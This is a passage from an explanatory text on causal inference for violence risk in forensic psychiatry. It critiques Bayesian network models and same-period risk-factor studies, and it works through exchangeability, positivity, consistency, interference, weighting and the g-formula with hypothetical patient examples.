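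Anger can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on when it is measured. Anger at discharge may influence both the doctor's choice of treatment and the later risk of violence, which would make it a confounder, but anger three months into treatment is a mediator. Analysts cannot use a single undated column for anger as either.

Repeated treatment decisions make this harder. When a team reviews the injection at six months, the patient's symptoms have been affected by the first prescription and will influence the next. Ordinary regression can't account for both roles at once, because it must either adjust for the symptoms or leave them out. Studies of long-term treatment therefore need methods that handle each decision in turn.

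### Why data alone rarely settle the arrows

Some patterns in data reveal the direction of arrows in the causal graph, though most are less helpful. For example, if two variables are unrelated in the population but related among people who share a value of a third variable, the third is probably a collider.

Suppose that delusions and violence go together, but the association disappears among people who are equally angry. Three graphs explain this equally well:

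- Delusions → anger → violence
- Delusions ← anger → violence
- Delusions ← anger ← violence

Researchers cannot tell the three graphs apart from these three measurements alone, however large the sample. Dates can rule out the last graph if the anger came before the violence. To tell the other two apart, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by treating the delusions. This would reduce violence if the first graph were right but not if the second were.

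The eight variables in the table above can form about 784 billion different graphs without loops. A large dataset that includes every common cause can rule out many of them, but psychiatric datasets are usually small and often omit common causes. Developers therefore rely on clinical knowledge for most of the arrows.

### A network for patients leaving medium security

The most developed attempt at a causal graph of psychiatric violence is a Bayesian network called DSVM-MSS. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. *Causal inference for violence risk management and decision support in forensic psychiatry* (Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues, 2015) describes the network, which was built to help teams decide on discharge from medium secure hospitals in England and Wales. The main dataset covered 386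 patients, 343 of them men, whom researchers followed up at six and twelve months. Over the year, 22% committed violence and 5% were convicted of a violent offence.

Two of the co-authors, a forensic psychiatrist and a forensic psychologist, drew the whole 80-variable graph. Most of the probabilities came from the data. The two experts also combined overlapping questionnaire items into single variables by hand. As printed, their rule codes "personal resources" as "no" for a patient who has a steady income, stable work, life goals, coping skills and organised leisure. This is presumably a slip in the text, but much depends on definitions like this one, and few readers will check them.

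In the graph, eight factors directly affected violence: cannabis, cocaine, stimulants, hazardous drinking, violent thoughts, anger, hostility and self-control. Anger and hostility had three levels each and the others two. Since violence was either present or absent, its probability table needed 3² × 2⁷ = 1,152 entries, far too many to estimate from 386 patients. The experts therefore combined some factors into intermediate variables. "Disinhibition" was present if any of the four kinds of substance use was, and "uncontrolled aggression" combined anger, hostility and self-control into three levels. Violence then depended directly only on these two variables and violent thoughts, which reduced the table to 3 × 2³ = 24 entries.

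The network now treats an occasional cannabis user and someone who combines cocaine, stimulants and heavy drinking as equally disinhibited. That may be a sensible compromise with so few patients, but it is an assumption not based on data.

#### Cutting the arrows into treatment

An ordinary Bayesian network estimates what to expect after observing something. Observing that a patient is in drug treatment raises the estimated probability that the patient has a drug problem, and with it the probability of violence. A team deciding whether to offer treatment needs a different calculation, because offering treatment doesn't cause a drug problem. "Graph surgery" adapts the network for this calculation by deleting every arrow into the treatment and keeping the rest.

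Among the 1,000 invented patients from the discussion of targets, 13.2% of those on the injection became violent. The rate was this high because doctors gave the injection mostly to severely ill patients, who made up 83% of those on it but 40% of all the patients. Surgery on the graph removes the arrow from severity to injection, which returns the share of severely ill patients to 40%. The risk becomes 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 4% = 8.4%, the figure given earlier for treating everyone.

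The treatments in DSVM-MSS are anger management, treatment for drug misuse and treatment for alcohol misuse. The network does not include antipsychotics, although most of these patients had schizophrenia. It represents treatment as working imperfectly, depending on the patient's motivation and response.

Graph surgery gives the right answer only if the remaining arrows and probabilities are right. The crucial ones are the treatment effects, which Constantinou and colleagues took from their earlier model of released prisoners because the hospital dataset did not record the three treatments. They relied on a comparison of treated and untreated people among 594 former prisoners with mental health problems, and nobody had assigned the treatments at random. The network's answers hold only if that comparison was free of confounding and the treatments have the same effects in patients leaving secure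 hospitals as in people leaving prison.

#### What the accuracy figures can and cannot test

Constantinou and colleagues compared their network's AUC with published AUCs for two checklists, the HCR-20 and the SAPROF (which lists protective factors), in the same group of patients.

| | Any violence, 0–6 months | Any violence, 0–12 months | Violent conviction, 0–6 months | Violent conviction, 0–12 months |
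|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVM-MSS | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.797 |
| HCR-20 (version 3) total | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.878 | 0.685 |
| SAPROF total | 0.764 | 0.692 | 0.814 | 0.674 |

They describe the results as moderate to significant improvements, which is true against some subscales, but none of the differences from the two total scores was statistically significant. At six months the network predicted any violence less well than both checklists. Its 12-month figures pool predictions made at discharge with predictions that used the six-month interviews, so it probably had more recent information than the checklists did. The figures for convictions rest on very few people, since only nine patients were convicted in the first six months.

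A better AUC would not have supported the claims about treatment. Two networks that differ only in the direction of one arrow can rank patients identically but predict different treatment effects. Here, the hospital data also contained no information about the three treatments, so the AUC could not show whether they had any effect.

The experts also checked the network by looking at charts of how the predicted risk changed with each factor and judging whether the changes were reasonable. For example, violent thoughts raised the average patient's predicted six-month risk from 13.7% to 31.5%. This check can catch mistakes in the tables, but the experts had drawn the network themselves, so their approval shows mainly that it matches their beliefs. Constantinou and colleagues point out that their chart for drug treatment shows what one can infer from seeing a patient in treatment, not how well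 the treatment works. They call for studies of whether decisions made with the network lead to better results.

A trial that randomised patients to one of the three treatments would test the claims directly, because researchers could compare the observed reduction in violence with the network's prediction.

### The prisoner model and its feedback study

The treatment effects came from a sister model, DSVM-P. For that model, Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues used data on 953 people released after sentences of at least two years for violent or sexual offences (*Risk assessment and risk management of violent reoffending among prisoners*). Its cross-validated AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the VRAG and 0.67 for the HCR-20 (version 2) in the same sample. The experts disagreed at first about which variables to include and which way some arrows should point, but settled this by discussion.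 Some of the links they had drawn formed loops and had to be removed, and the data did not support others.

This paper simulates the effects of treatment over five years. For a person with active psychotic symptoms and no other active problems, psychiatric treatment lowered the risk of a violent reconviction from 43% to 24%, a relative reduction of 43%. The paper reports a 24% reduction from alcohol treatment, but the risks printed beside that figure, 13.9% without treatment and 7.9% with a full response, also give a relative reduction of 43%. These numbers need to be recalculated before they are used to rank the treatments.

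The model gave a 64% risk to people with high danger levels for aggression and mental illness, but only 26% to those who also had a high danger level for substance misuse. Constantinou and colleagues suggest that this combination might pick out disturbed people who are not criminals, and say that it needs further study. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the model had sparse data on this small subgroup. Neither explanation implies that substance misuse protects such people.

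In *Improving risk management for violence in mental health services* (Coid, Ullrich and Kallis, 2016), 20 professionals, mostly psychiatrists and psychologists, tried the prisoner model at two conferences with a researcher working the software, and 15 completed a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the relevance of its questions at 4.50 on average and its recommendation of targets similar to their own at 4.27. They were less sure that it would save time (3.39) or be more useful than tools like the HCR-20 (3.46). One participant wrote, "Numbers confuse me", and another pointed to a lack of evidence for medical treatment.

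These ratings are encouraging for a prototype, but the high score for similar targets measures agreement between the model and its users, and both could be wrong. Coid and colleagues say that the exercise cannot replace a full evaluation. Their sample included no nurses, although community nurses would probably be among the main users.

### When the rating and the violence share the same six months

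Many of the same researchers also tried to identify causes from the timing of risk factors. In *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015) studied 409 patients discharged to the community from 32 medium secure units in England and Wales, the same population that DSVM-MSS drew on. Researchers rated the HCR-20 and SAPROF at discharge, six months and twelve months by interviewing a member of staff who knew the patient and reading the files. Fifty-four patients were violent in the first six months and 43 in the next six.

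Coid and colleagues' "predictive" analysis used the rating for one six-month period to predict violence in the next, while their "causal" analysis compared ratings and violence from the same six months. They argue that dynamic risk factors come and go, so a rating from the previous period may describe a state that has passed, and a real cause can then look like a poor predictor.

The same-period associations were much stronger. The table gives AUCs and odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of violence are multiplied as the rating goes up.

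| HCR-20 item | AUC, rated in earlier period | AUC, rated in same period | Odds ratio, earlier period | Odds ratio, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ideation or intent | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 6.98 |
| Instability | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.82 | 5.41 |
| Symptoms of major mental disorder | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Stress or coping | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 8.35 |
| Living situation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
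| Total of the five clinical items | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.67 |

The confidence interval for violent ideation runs from 3.85 to 12.65. The abstract gives the lower end as 13.85, which is impossible because it is higher than the estimate.

Coid and colleagues conclude that methods like the same-period analysis should replace prediction if the aim is to manage risk. Their point about fading risk factors is good and explains why a rating at discharge can miss a relapse in month four. But calling the second analysis causal goes too far, because the stronger associations have at least three other explanations.

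One problem is reverse causation. A patient who hits a neighbour in February may lose his flat, face the police and fall out with his care team. When he is rated in June, he is under stress, coping badly and resisting supervision, all because of the assault.

The raters could also know the outcome. The same staff interview and files supplied both the ratings and most of the information about violence. Someone who knows that a patient attacked a relative will find it hard to say that he had no violent intent. Self-control was the strongest protective factor, but Coid and colleagues write that poor self-control is "indicated by a history of previous violence in this study".

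Raters' hindsight alone could produce an odds ratio close to the one observed. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 patients become violent and that violent thoughts have no influence on violence, so that 20% of both groups have them (28 of the 140 violent patients and 172 of the 860 others). If raters who know about the violence also mark violent thoughts as present in half of the other 112 violent patients, the item is present in 84 of the 140. The odds ratio then rises from 1 to 6, and the AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Nobody knows how often hindsight affected the actual ratings.

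Some third event in the same period, such as a return to stimulants, could also have caused both the instability and the violence.

The items in the table fit both explanations, so they do not help to choose between them. The items whose associations grew most describe mood, intent and behaviour. These change quickly, as the causal explanation requires, but knowledge of an assault would also affect their ratings most. The association for housing hardly grew, and housing both changes more slowly and is easier to rate objectively.

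Coid and colleagues concede that they had no information on the order of events within each period. They defend their interpretation by arguing that it makes more clinical sense for instability to lead to violence than the reverse. That may well be true on average, but the objection about raters would apply even if violence never made anybody unstable.

The weak results in the predictive analysis are also ambiguous. Symptoms in one period had no association with violence in the next (odds ratio 1.01). Symptoms may have no effect on violence, or an effect that ends within weeks. Staff may also have noticed the symptoms and treated them, which the graph would show as a path from symptoms to treatment to less violence. In that case, symptoms failed to predict violence because treatment prevented it.

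Coid and colleagues then put several items into one model. When it included violent ideation, instability and stress, the odds ratio for symptoms fell from 3.00 to 1.07, so they named those three as the key targets. But if symptoms lead to violence through these three items, the items are mediators, and adjusting for them hides the effect of symptoms, just as adjusting for relapse hid the effect of the injection. They partly accept this, saying that the three may result from a worsening illness and recommending that psychosis be treated as a priority. They also warn that the model had too many variables for the number of violent patients.

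### Persecutory delusions and anger

The dispute about timing matters most for delusions, the symptom that antipsychotics are supposed to treat. Studies that measured symptoms and violence at the same time often found an association, but according to *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence*, some prospective studies found none. *Correlates of Future Violence* (2019) reports that paranoid thinking is linked to violence in community samples, while delusions have shown no consistent association.

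Much of this evidence comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed 1,136 American psychiatric patients after discharge. Persecutory delusions in one ten-week period did not predict violence in the next. *Delusions, Anger, and Serious Violence* (Ullrich, Keers and Coid, 2014) reanalysed the data to see whether specific delusions were associated with violence around the same time. Coid and colleagues (2015) report that, in patients with psychotic illness, persecutory delusions were substantially associated with violence in the same ten weeks, and that anger arising from the delusions mediated the association. Asking patients about ten weeks is better than asking staff about six months, but it still doesn't show whether the delusions and anger came before the violence.

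In a different reanalysis, reported by the medical news site Healio (2015), Jennifer Skeem and colleagues found that psychosis directly preceded only 11.5% of 305 violent incidents involving 100 repeatedly violent patients. Only 15% of the patients in the study had schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, so psychosis would probably precede a larger share of incidents in a secure hospital. In a mixed group like this one, however, even a perfect treatment for psychosis would not prevent most of the violence.

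Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2018), in *Shifts in positive and negative psychotic symptoms and anger*, tested whether changes in symptoms were associated with violence in the same six months, using the same 409 patients from medium security. With every symptom except anger in the model, increasing suspiciousness had an odds ratio of 1.76 for violence. Adding anger reduced this to 1.22, which was no longer statistically significant. Anger's odds ratio was 2.27 with or without suspiciousness in the model. In a companion analysis of these patients, Ullrich, Keers and colleagues (2018), in *Acting on delusions*, estimated that anger explained 84% of the association between suspiciousness and violence. They concluded that services should target anger first and that treating delusional beliefs is secondary.

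That conclusion depends on the direction of the arrow between delusions and anger, which the data cannot establish. If delusions cause the anger, then treating the delusions would remove the anger as well, and the 84% would be a reason to treat them. If anger comes first and produces both the suspicion and the violence, treating the delusions would achieve little. Coid and colleagues suggest that shifts in anger may come before delusions form or intensify, but later in the same paper they call it more plausible that persecutory delusions lead to anger and then to violence. Psychiatric News' *Threat Delusions Linked to Violence in First-Episode Psychosis* raises the possibility that anger is part of the delusion and not a reaction to it. In that case, it makes little sense to ask what would happen if a doctor changed one and left the other alone.

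The figure of 84% is also doubtful because anger may be a collider, provoked by both delusions and stimulants. If so, among equally angry patients, those without delusions are more likely to have taken stimulants, which may also lead to violence in other ways. Adjusting for anger would then make the patients with delusions look safer than they are and exaggerate the share of the effect that passes through anger.

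The dates are also a problem, because the symptom ratings described the patient's last month but the violence could have happened at any time in the previous six. If incidents were spread evenly, about five in six happened before the month that the rating covered. The anger used to explain violence would then often be anger that staff observed afterwards. The paper lists not knowing the order of events among its limitations. It also notes that cognitive behavioural therapy has reduced violence in patients with psychosis but may do less for their anger. If that is right, anger cannot be the only route to violence.

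Other research also leaves the order of events unclear. *Paranoid Ideation and Violence*, an analysis of seven population surveys, found that paranoid thinking was still linked to violence after adjustment, whereas other disorders and symptoms explained the links between violence and the remaining psychotic experiences. Machine learning has not solved this problem either. *Delusional themes and forensic status in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* used a model to separate forensic from general psychiatric patients, with an AUC of 0.81. Aggressive themes appeared in the delusions of 69% of the forensic patients and 19% of the others. The study could not establish whether these delusions came before the offence or developed afterwards, perhaps as a justification or during years in hospital.

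More accurate dates for anger and delusions would have to come from frequent, short assessments that record mood and beliefs before any violence occurs, as in studies of week-by-week triggers of violence. Coid and colleagues recommend having patients report their experiences repeatedly in daily life. They also asked the discharged patients whether they would have agreed to repeated interviews, and only 40% said yes. Some of those who would have refused later became violent, so the patients whose anger and delusions most need dating are among the hardest to study this way.

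## Testing the assumptions against psychiatric records

A causal graph shows which variables a developer should adjust for. Interpreting the adjusted comparison as the effect of the treatment requires four assumptions. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls three of them "often heroic" in studies without randomisation. All four are questionable in psychiatric records, and a developer can check some of them much better than others.

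### The four assumptions

As before, A is 1 for patients who start the injection at discharge and 0 for the others, Y is violence in the following year, X is the recorded features, and Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under option a.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Y(a) ⊥ A \| X, for a = 0 and a = 1 | Among patients with the same recorded features, those on and off the injection would have had the same risk under the same treatment |
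| Positivity | P(A = a \| X = x) > 0 for every x in the population | Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the injection and some chance of not getting it |
| Consistency | If A = a, then Y = Y(a) | "The injection" means something definite enough for a treated patient's actual outcome to be the outcome under it |
| No interference | Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ) | Patient i's outcome depends on patient i's own treatment and on nobody else's |

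The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Exchangeability assumes that treated patients and similar untreated patients would have been violent equally often if both groups had received the injection, and equally often if neither had. It concerns these potential outcomes, not the observed outcome Y. If the injection works, Y will depend on A, because treated patients will be violent less often than similar untreated ones.

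Randomly assigning patients in a trial ensures positivity and, apart from chance differences, exchangeability. The trial protocol largely ensures consistency by fixing the drug and the dose. But randomising individual patients does not stop them from affecting one another, so the assumption of no interference can still fail. According to *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021), researchers often combine consistency and no interference as the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.

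### Standardisation and weighting

The developer wants P(Y(a) = 1), the risk if everyone received option a, but the records show Y(a) only for the patients who received it. The four assumptions close this gap. No interference means that each patient has just one outcome under each option, so the overall risk is the average of the risks in each kind of patient, weighted by how common that kind is:

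P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x)

Under exchangeability, patients who received option a have the same risk under it as everyone else with their features. Positivity guarantees that there are some of them for every x. The developer can therefore restrict the first term to them:

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x)

For these patients Y(a) is the outcome that actually happened, by consistency:

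P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x)

Everything on the right can now come from records. This is the standardisation formula.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients leaving hospital, the crude comparison made the injection look harmful, with violence in 13.2% of patients on it and 8.9% of those off it. Severe illness is the only confounder, and 40% of the patients have it. Standardising by severity gives:

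- Everyone on the injection: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 4% = 8.4%
- Nobody on the injection: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15.0%

The injection therefore lowers the risk by 6.6 percentage points.

Inverse probability of treatment weighting gives the same answer through a different calculation. It weights each patient by 1 / P(A = a | X), where a is the option the patient received. Severely ill patients had a 75% chance of receiving the injection, so each one who received it counts as 1.33 people and each one who did not counts as 4. Less ill patients had a 10% chance, so the weights are 10 for those who received the injection and 1.11 for those who did not.

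| Group | Patients | Violent | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, injection | 300 | 45 | 1.33 | 400 | 60 |
| Less ill, injection | 60 | 2.4 | 10 | 600 | 24 |
| Severely ill, no injection | 100 | 30 | 4 | 400 | 120 |
| Less ill, no injection | 540 | 27 | 1.11 | 600 | 30 |

(The 2.4 is an expected number.) Each treatment group now stands for all 1,000 patients, with the same mix of severity, and the risks are 84 and 150 per 1,000. In symbols, the weighted risk is the mean of I(A = a) × Y / P(A = a | X), where I(A = a) is 1 for patients who received option a and 0 for the rest. Written out by kind of patient, this becomes

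Σₓ [1 / P(A = a | X = x)] × P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) × P(A = a | X = x) × P(X = x)

The probability of treatment cancels and leaves the standardisation formula, so weighting and standardisation are equivalent. Standardisation uses the risk of violence for each kind of patient instead of the chance of treatment used in weighting.

### When the record omits severity

Suppose the service never recorded severity. The file then shows only that 47 of 360 patients on the injection became violent, and 57 of 640 off it. At least three different worlds would produce exactly these numbers:

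- The injection lowers the risk from 15.0% to 8.4%, and doctors give it mainly to severely ill patients.
- The injection does nothing, and doctors give it to patients whose risk is 13.2% with or without it.
- The injection raises the risk from 8.9% to 13.2%, and doctors choose patients for reasons unrelated to violence.

Because the file is the same in each world, a causal forest or a neural network would return the same answer in each, and that answer can be right in at most one of them. In the textbook's terms, the effect is not identifiable, because several values of it fit the data.

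More patients would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the crude difference runs from about 0.1 to 8.4 points of apparent harm. With 100,000, it would run from 3.8 to 4.7 points, even further from the true reduction of 6.6 points. Extra variables help only to the extent that they are proxies for severity.

### Insight, clinical judgement and stopping medication

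Exchangeability fails when the record leaves out something that influences both the treatment and the later violence. Nobody can test for this directly, because a test would need the risk of violence that treated patients would have had without treatment, which no one can observe.

Insight is a likely confounder. It influences whether patients accept an injection, and *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* summarises research linking poor insight to missed medication and missed medication to violence. Ramu, Kolliakou and colleagues (2019) write in *Recorded poor insight as a predictor of service use outcomes* that the fixed fields of electronic records "invariably fail to record this construct". They trained a program to find statements about insight in the free-text notes of 2,026 people in London with a first episode of psychosis,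 and it found poor insight in 46% of them. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and other features, these patients had three times the odds of a compulsory admission within a year, and the number of different antipsychotics they received was about a third higher.

Insight is linked to both coercion and prescribing, so an analysis of treatment cannot safely leave it out. But extracting it from notes recovers it only partly. Of the statements the program labelled as poor insight, 73% were labelled correctly, and it missed 17% of the statements that did describe poor insight. Clinicians may also mention insight mostly when it is poor.

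In *A proxy measure of clinical insight in psychosis* (López-Díaz, Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians read 134 notes on 106 Spanish patients and judged the patients' insight. Their judgements correlated at 0.61 with a formal scale and classified 79% of cases correctly as good or poor insight. The researchers consider this good validity, which it is for many purposes, but it may be far too low to remove confounding, as the 1,000-patient example can show.

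Suppose the record gives the right severity for 80% of patients, whatever their treatment or outcome. It then labels 440 patients as severely ill, including 120 who are not, and misses 80 who are. Standardising by this label gives a risk of 12.0% with the injection and 10.3% without it. The injection still looks harmful, and the adjustment removes less than a quarter of the bias. Developers who write that they "adjusted for severity" should say how well they measured severity.

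Clinical judgement is even harder to capture. A psychiatrist may choose the injection because a patient's sister rang, or because he seemed frightening in a way that no rating scale covers. This kind of confounding makes the treatment look worse than it is. Patients' reasons for stopping medication often make it look better than it is. Somebody who starts using stimulants may miss appointments, run out of tablets and become violent, and an analysis without data on the stimulant use will attribute the violence to the missed tablets. Since both kinds of confounding affect the same records, a developer may not know even the direction of the remaining bias.

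A factor that influences treatment needs adjustment only if it is also linked to violence in some other way. If one consultant prefers injections and another doesn't, but their patients are alike and get the same care apart from the injections, the consultants' preferences need no adjustment. Preferences become confounders if, say, the consultant who prefers injections also runs a better-staffed clinic.

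A service can partly check whether its records are adequate for estimating a treatment's effect by asking doctors to record, when they prescribe, how likely they think violence is and why they chose the treatment. If adding these answers to the analysis changes the estimated effect a great deal, the original records were inadequate. If the estimate barely changes, that is reassuring only about the reasons doctors are aware of and willing to write down.

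### Patients whom services always treat

Positivity fails when a service gives the same treatment to every patient of some kind. If the doctors in the example gave the injection to all 400 severely ill patients, the records would have no data on such patients' risk without it.

Software may return a number anyway. Weighting would scale up the 540 untreated patients, who are all less ill, to represent 600 patients, 30 of whom become violent. Dividing by all 1,000 patients gives an untreated risk of 3%, and dividing by the 600 gives 5%. Both are below the 8.4% risk with the injection, so the drug again looks harmful, even though the developer has recorded severity perfectly, because the comparison is now between different groups of people.

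A regression model can make the gap harder to notice. If it assumes that the injection lowers every patient's risk by the same number of percentage points, it will estimate a reduction of one point from the less ill patients and predict an untreated risk of 16% for the severely ill. The true figure is 30%, but nothing in the data would reveal the error.

Estimates are also unreliable when almost all severely ill patients are treated. Suppose 99% of them receive the injection and only four do not, so that each of the four counts as 100 people. Each one who becomes violent then adds ten percentage points to the estimated untreated risk. There is a 24% chance that none of them does, which gives an estimate of 3%, and a 41% chance that exactly one does, which gives 13%. A larger sample would fix this, but it would not help if a rule forbade discharge without an injection, because no untreated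 patients would ever appear in the data.

Violations of positivity, unlike violations of exchangeability, can show up in the data. The developer can estimate each patient's probability of treatment, known as the propensity score, and look for groups in which it is close to 0 or 1. A few very large weights are another warning sign. Positivity only has to hold for the variables needed for exchangeability, so it is not a problem if all patients with some irrelevant characteristic get the same treatment.

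The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Adding variables makes exchangeability more plausible but splits the patients into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 groups, more than there are patients in the example. A model then has to smooth over the empty groups, and the result depends partly on the smoothing.

One remedy is to leave out the patients whom the service always treats and estimate the effect among the rest. This is honest if the developer discloses the exclusion, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining patients. In forensic psychiatry, the excluded patients may be the ones staff worry about most.

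### What counts as treatment

Consistency would be trivially true if every treated patient received the same thing. But "antipsychotic treatment" in a record may mean clozapine tablets or a monthly injection, at an effective dose or one too low to work, with the patient's agreement or under a legal order. The comparison group is also mixed, since patients not receiving the injection may be taking tablets or nothing.

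Compulsion is especially likely to matter. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Violence by Psychiatric Acute Inpatients* cites research in which patients often described seclusion, restraint and enforced medication as traumatic, and reports that these measures can themselves provoke aggression. Suppose severely ill patients have a risk of 10% on an injection they agreed to and 20% on one they were forced to accept, and the compulsion itself causes the difference. The risk on the injection is then 15% in a service where half of the injections are compulsory, as in the example, and 19% in another service using the same drug, where 90% are compulsory. Both services could calculate correctly and still get different values for "the effect of the injection".

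*Causal Inference* gives a similar example from surgery. Two randomised trials with the same patients and the same protocol can get different results if the protocol does not specify which surgeons operate on the most difficult cases.

The problem is worse for states such as anger than for treatments. The textbook argues that "the effect of obesity" is too vague to estimate, because the effect of weighing more depends on whether the weight came from eating more or exercising less. The same objection applies to the dynamic risk factors in violence tools. Anger could fall because of therapy, sedation or a move away from an abusive relative, and these would probably not have the same effect on violence. When a model predicts a 30% lower risk "if anger were reduced", the team still does not know which intervention would achieve that. Someone building such a model should instead estimate the effect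 of a specific therapy.

To check consistency, the developer writes down the treatment as a trial protocol would, with the drug, dose range, interval, legal status and the care that the comparison group receives, then counts how many patients in the records received that version. If none did, the records cannot be used to estimate its effect, even though the protocol is clear. If the records contain several versions, the developer can estimate the effect of each. But doctors choose compulsion for the patients who worry them, so comparing the versions requires its own adjustment.

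The definition of a treatment always stays somewhat vague, and it doesn't need to include details like the day of the week on which a nurse gives the injection. People who know the treatment have to judge which differences matter, and they may be wrong.

### Patients who share a ward

One patient's treatment can easily change how others behave in hospital, and treating that patient well may prevent an assault by someone else on the ward. The same review of acute wards reports that witnessing violence can leave other patients angry, frightened and unable to sleep. *Aggression on the psychiatric ward*, another systematic review, cites a study that found more conflict where more of the patients had been admitted as a risk to others.

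On a hypothetical ward, each patient's risk of violence is 20% if nobody gets a new treatment. Getting the treatment lowers a patient's own risk by 5 percentage points. Treating all the other patients lowers it by a further 10 points, and treating half of them lowers it by 5. If half the ward is treated, the risk is 10% for treated patients and 15% for untreated patients, so comparing the two groups suggests a benefit of 5 points. Treating the whole ward would lower the risk from 20% to 5%, a benefit three times as large. The untreated patients' risk is not what it would be if nobody were treated, because treating the others has already lowered it.

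Interference could also make a treatment look better than it is. If staff spend their time with the patients on a new programme and neglect the others, the neglected patients may become more violent, and comparing the two groups would then overstate the programme's benefit.

Many interventions apply to whole wards. *Violence rate dropped during a shift to individualized patient-oriented care*, a study of a high-security ward, treats ward culture and staffing as influences on violence. It cites a threefold rise in violent incidents on an acute ward, which was strongly associated with the loss of permanent nurses. When staffing changes like this, the ward is the natural unit of treatment, and the comparison should be between wards or between periods on the same ward.

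Researchers who want to keep the patient as the unit can replace the no-interference assumption with a weaker one. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) describes "neighborhood interference", in which a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and that of a defined set of neighbours. On a ward, each patient would have potential outcomes Y(a, e), where a is the patient's own treatment and e is the share of fellow patients on the treatment. Positivity must then hold for each combination of a and e. If every ward treats either all of its patients or none, the data include no untreated patients on treated wards, so the effect of a patient's own treatment cannot be separated from the effect of fellow patients' treatment.

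A developer can roughly check for interference by comparing violence among untreated patients on wards where many patients are treated and on wards where few are. A clear difference suggests interference, unless the wards also differ in staffing or in the patients they admit. Interference is probably a smaller problem for patients living in the community, although people who live together or use drugs together may influence one another.

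### Symptoms that change between visits

When teams review patients repeatedly, earlier treatment affects the symptoms they see at each review, and those symptoms affect which treatment they choose next. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV before 2016, when doctors started drugs only after a patient's immune cell count had fallen. The drugs raised the count, and doctors used the count to decide on further treatment.

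In a hypothetical example, 10,000 patients are seen at discharge and again six months later. At discharge, half of them, chosen at random, start the injection. By six months, troubling symptoms have returned in 20% of those on the injection and 60% of those off it. Doctors then give the injection for the next six months to 80% of patients with symptoms and 40% of those without, regardless of earlier treatment. During that time, the risk of violence among patients with symptoms is 20% off the injection and 10% on it. Among patients without symptoms, it is 4% off the injection and 2% on it.

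The question is how much violence there would be if everybody had the injection at both visits, compared with neither. Two ordinary analyses and one correct one give different answers:

| Analysis | Always injected | Never injected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore symptoms | 4.7% | 9.3% | −4.7 points |
| Adjust for symptoms at six months | 5.2% | 10.4% | −5.2 points |
| G-formula | 3.6% | 13.6% | −10.0 points |

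Ignoring symptoms biases the comparison because doctors are more likely to continue the injection for patients who are doing badly. Of the 5,000 people who had the first injection, 20% developed symptoms, compared with 33% of those who also had the second. Adjusting for symptoms removes this confounding, but it applies the same overall symptom rate, 40%, to both strategies and so leaves out the benefit that the first injection had by preventing symptoms.

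The g-formula extends standardisation to several decisions. It averages over symptoms, as before, but uses the rate of symptoms that would follow from each strategy:

P(Y(a₀, a₁) = 1) = Σₗ P(Y = 1 | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁) × P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the two treatments, and L₁ is symptoms at six months. This gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% for patients always on the injection and 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6% for those never on it.

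The g-formula is one of three "g-methods". The second, weighting, counts each patient as 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of the two treatment decisions. A patient with symptoms who had both injections counts as 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 people, and one without symptoms as 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5, which again gives 3.6%. The third, g-estimation, looks for the effect size that, once removed from the outcomes, leaves no difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients with the same history at each visit.

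Ordinary adjustment can also show an effect where none exists. The textbook gives the example of a hypothetical trial in which 32,000 people with HIV receive a treatment that has no effect on their final health score. Comparing those always treated with those never treated gives a difference of −13.3 points. Adjusting for the immune cell count measured midway through the trial still gives −8, because the count is a collider, affected by both the early treatment and hidden damage to the immune system. The g-formula gives the correct answer, 0.

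These methods need exchangeability at every visit, given the treatment and symptoms up to that point. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that this requires repeated measurements of the treatment and everything that influences it, which the data may not include, and that the methods are hard to apply without statistical expertise. Past treatment must also be recorded accurately, but records usually show what a doctor prescribed, which the patient may not have taken. Errors in the record of past treatment can make later treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. This is less of a problem with injections because a nurse gives them.

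Positivity also becomes harder to satisfy. Reviews every six months for five years involve ten decisions, and with two options at each there are 1,024 possible treatment sequences. Most patients will have followed none of the sequences the service is interested in.

### How much confounding would overturn a result

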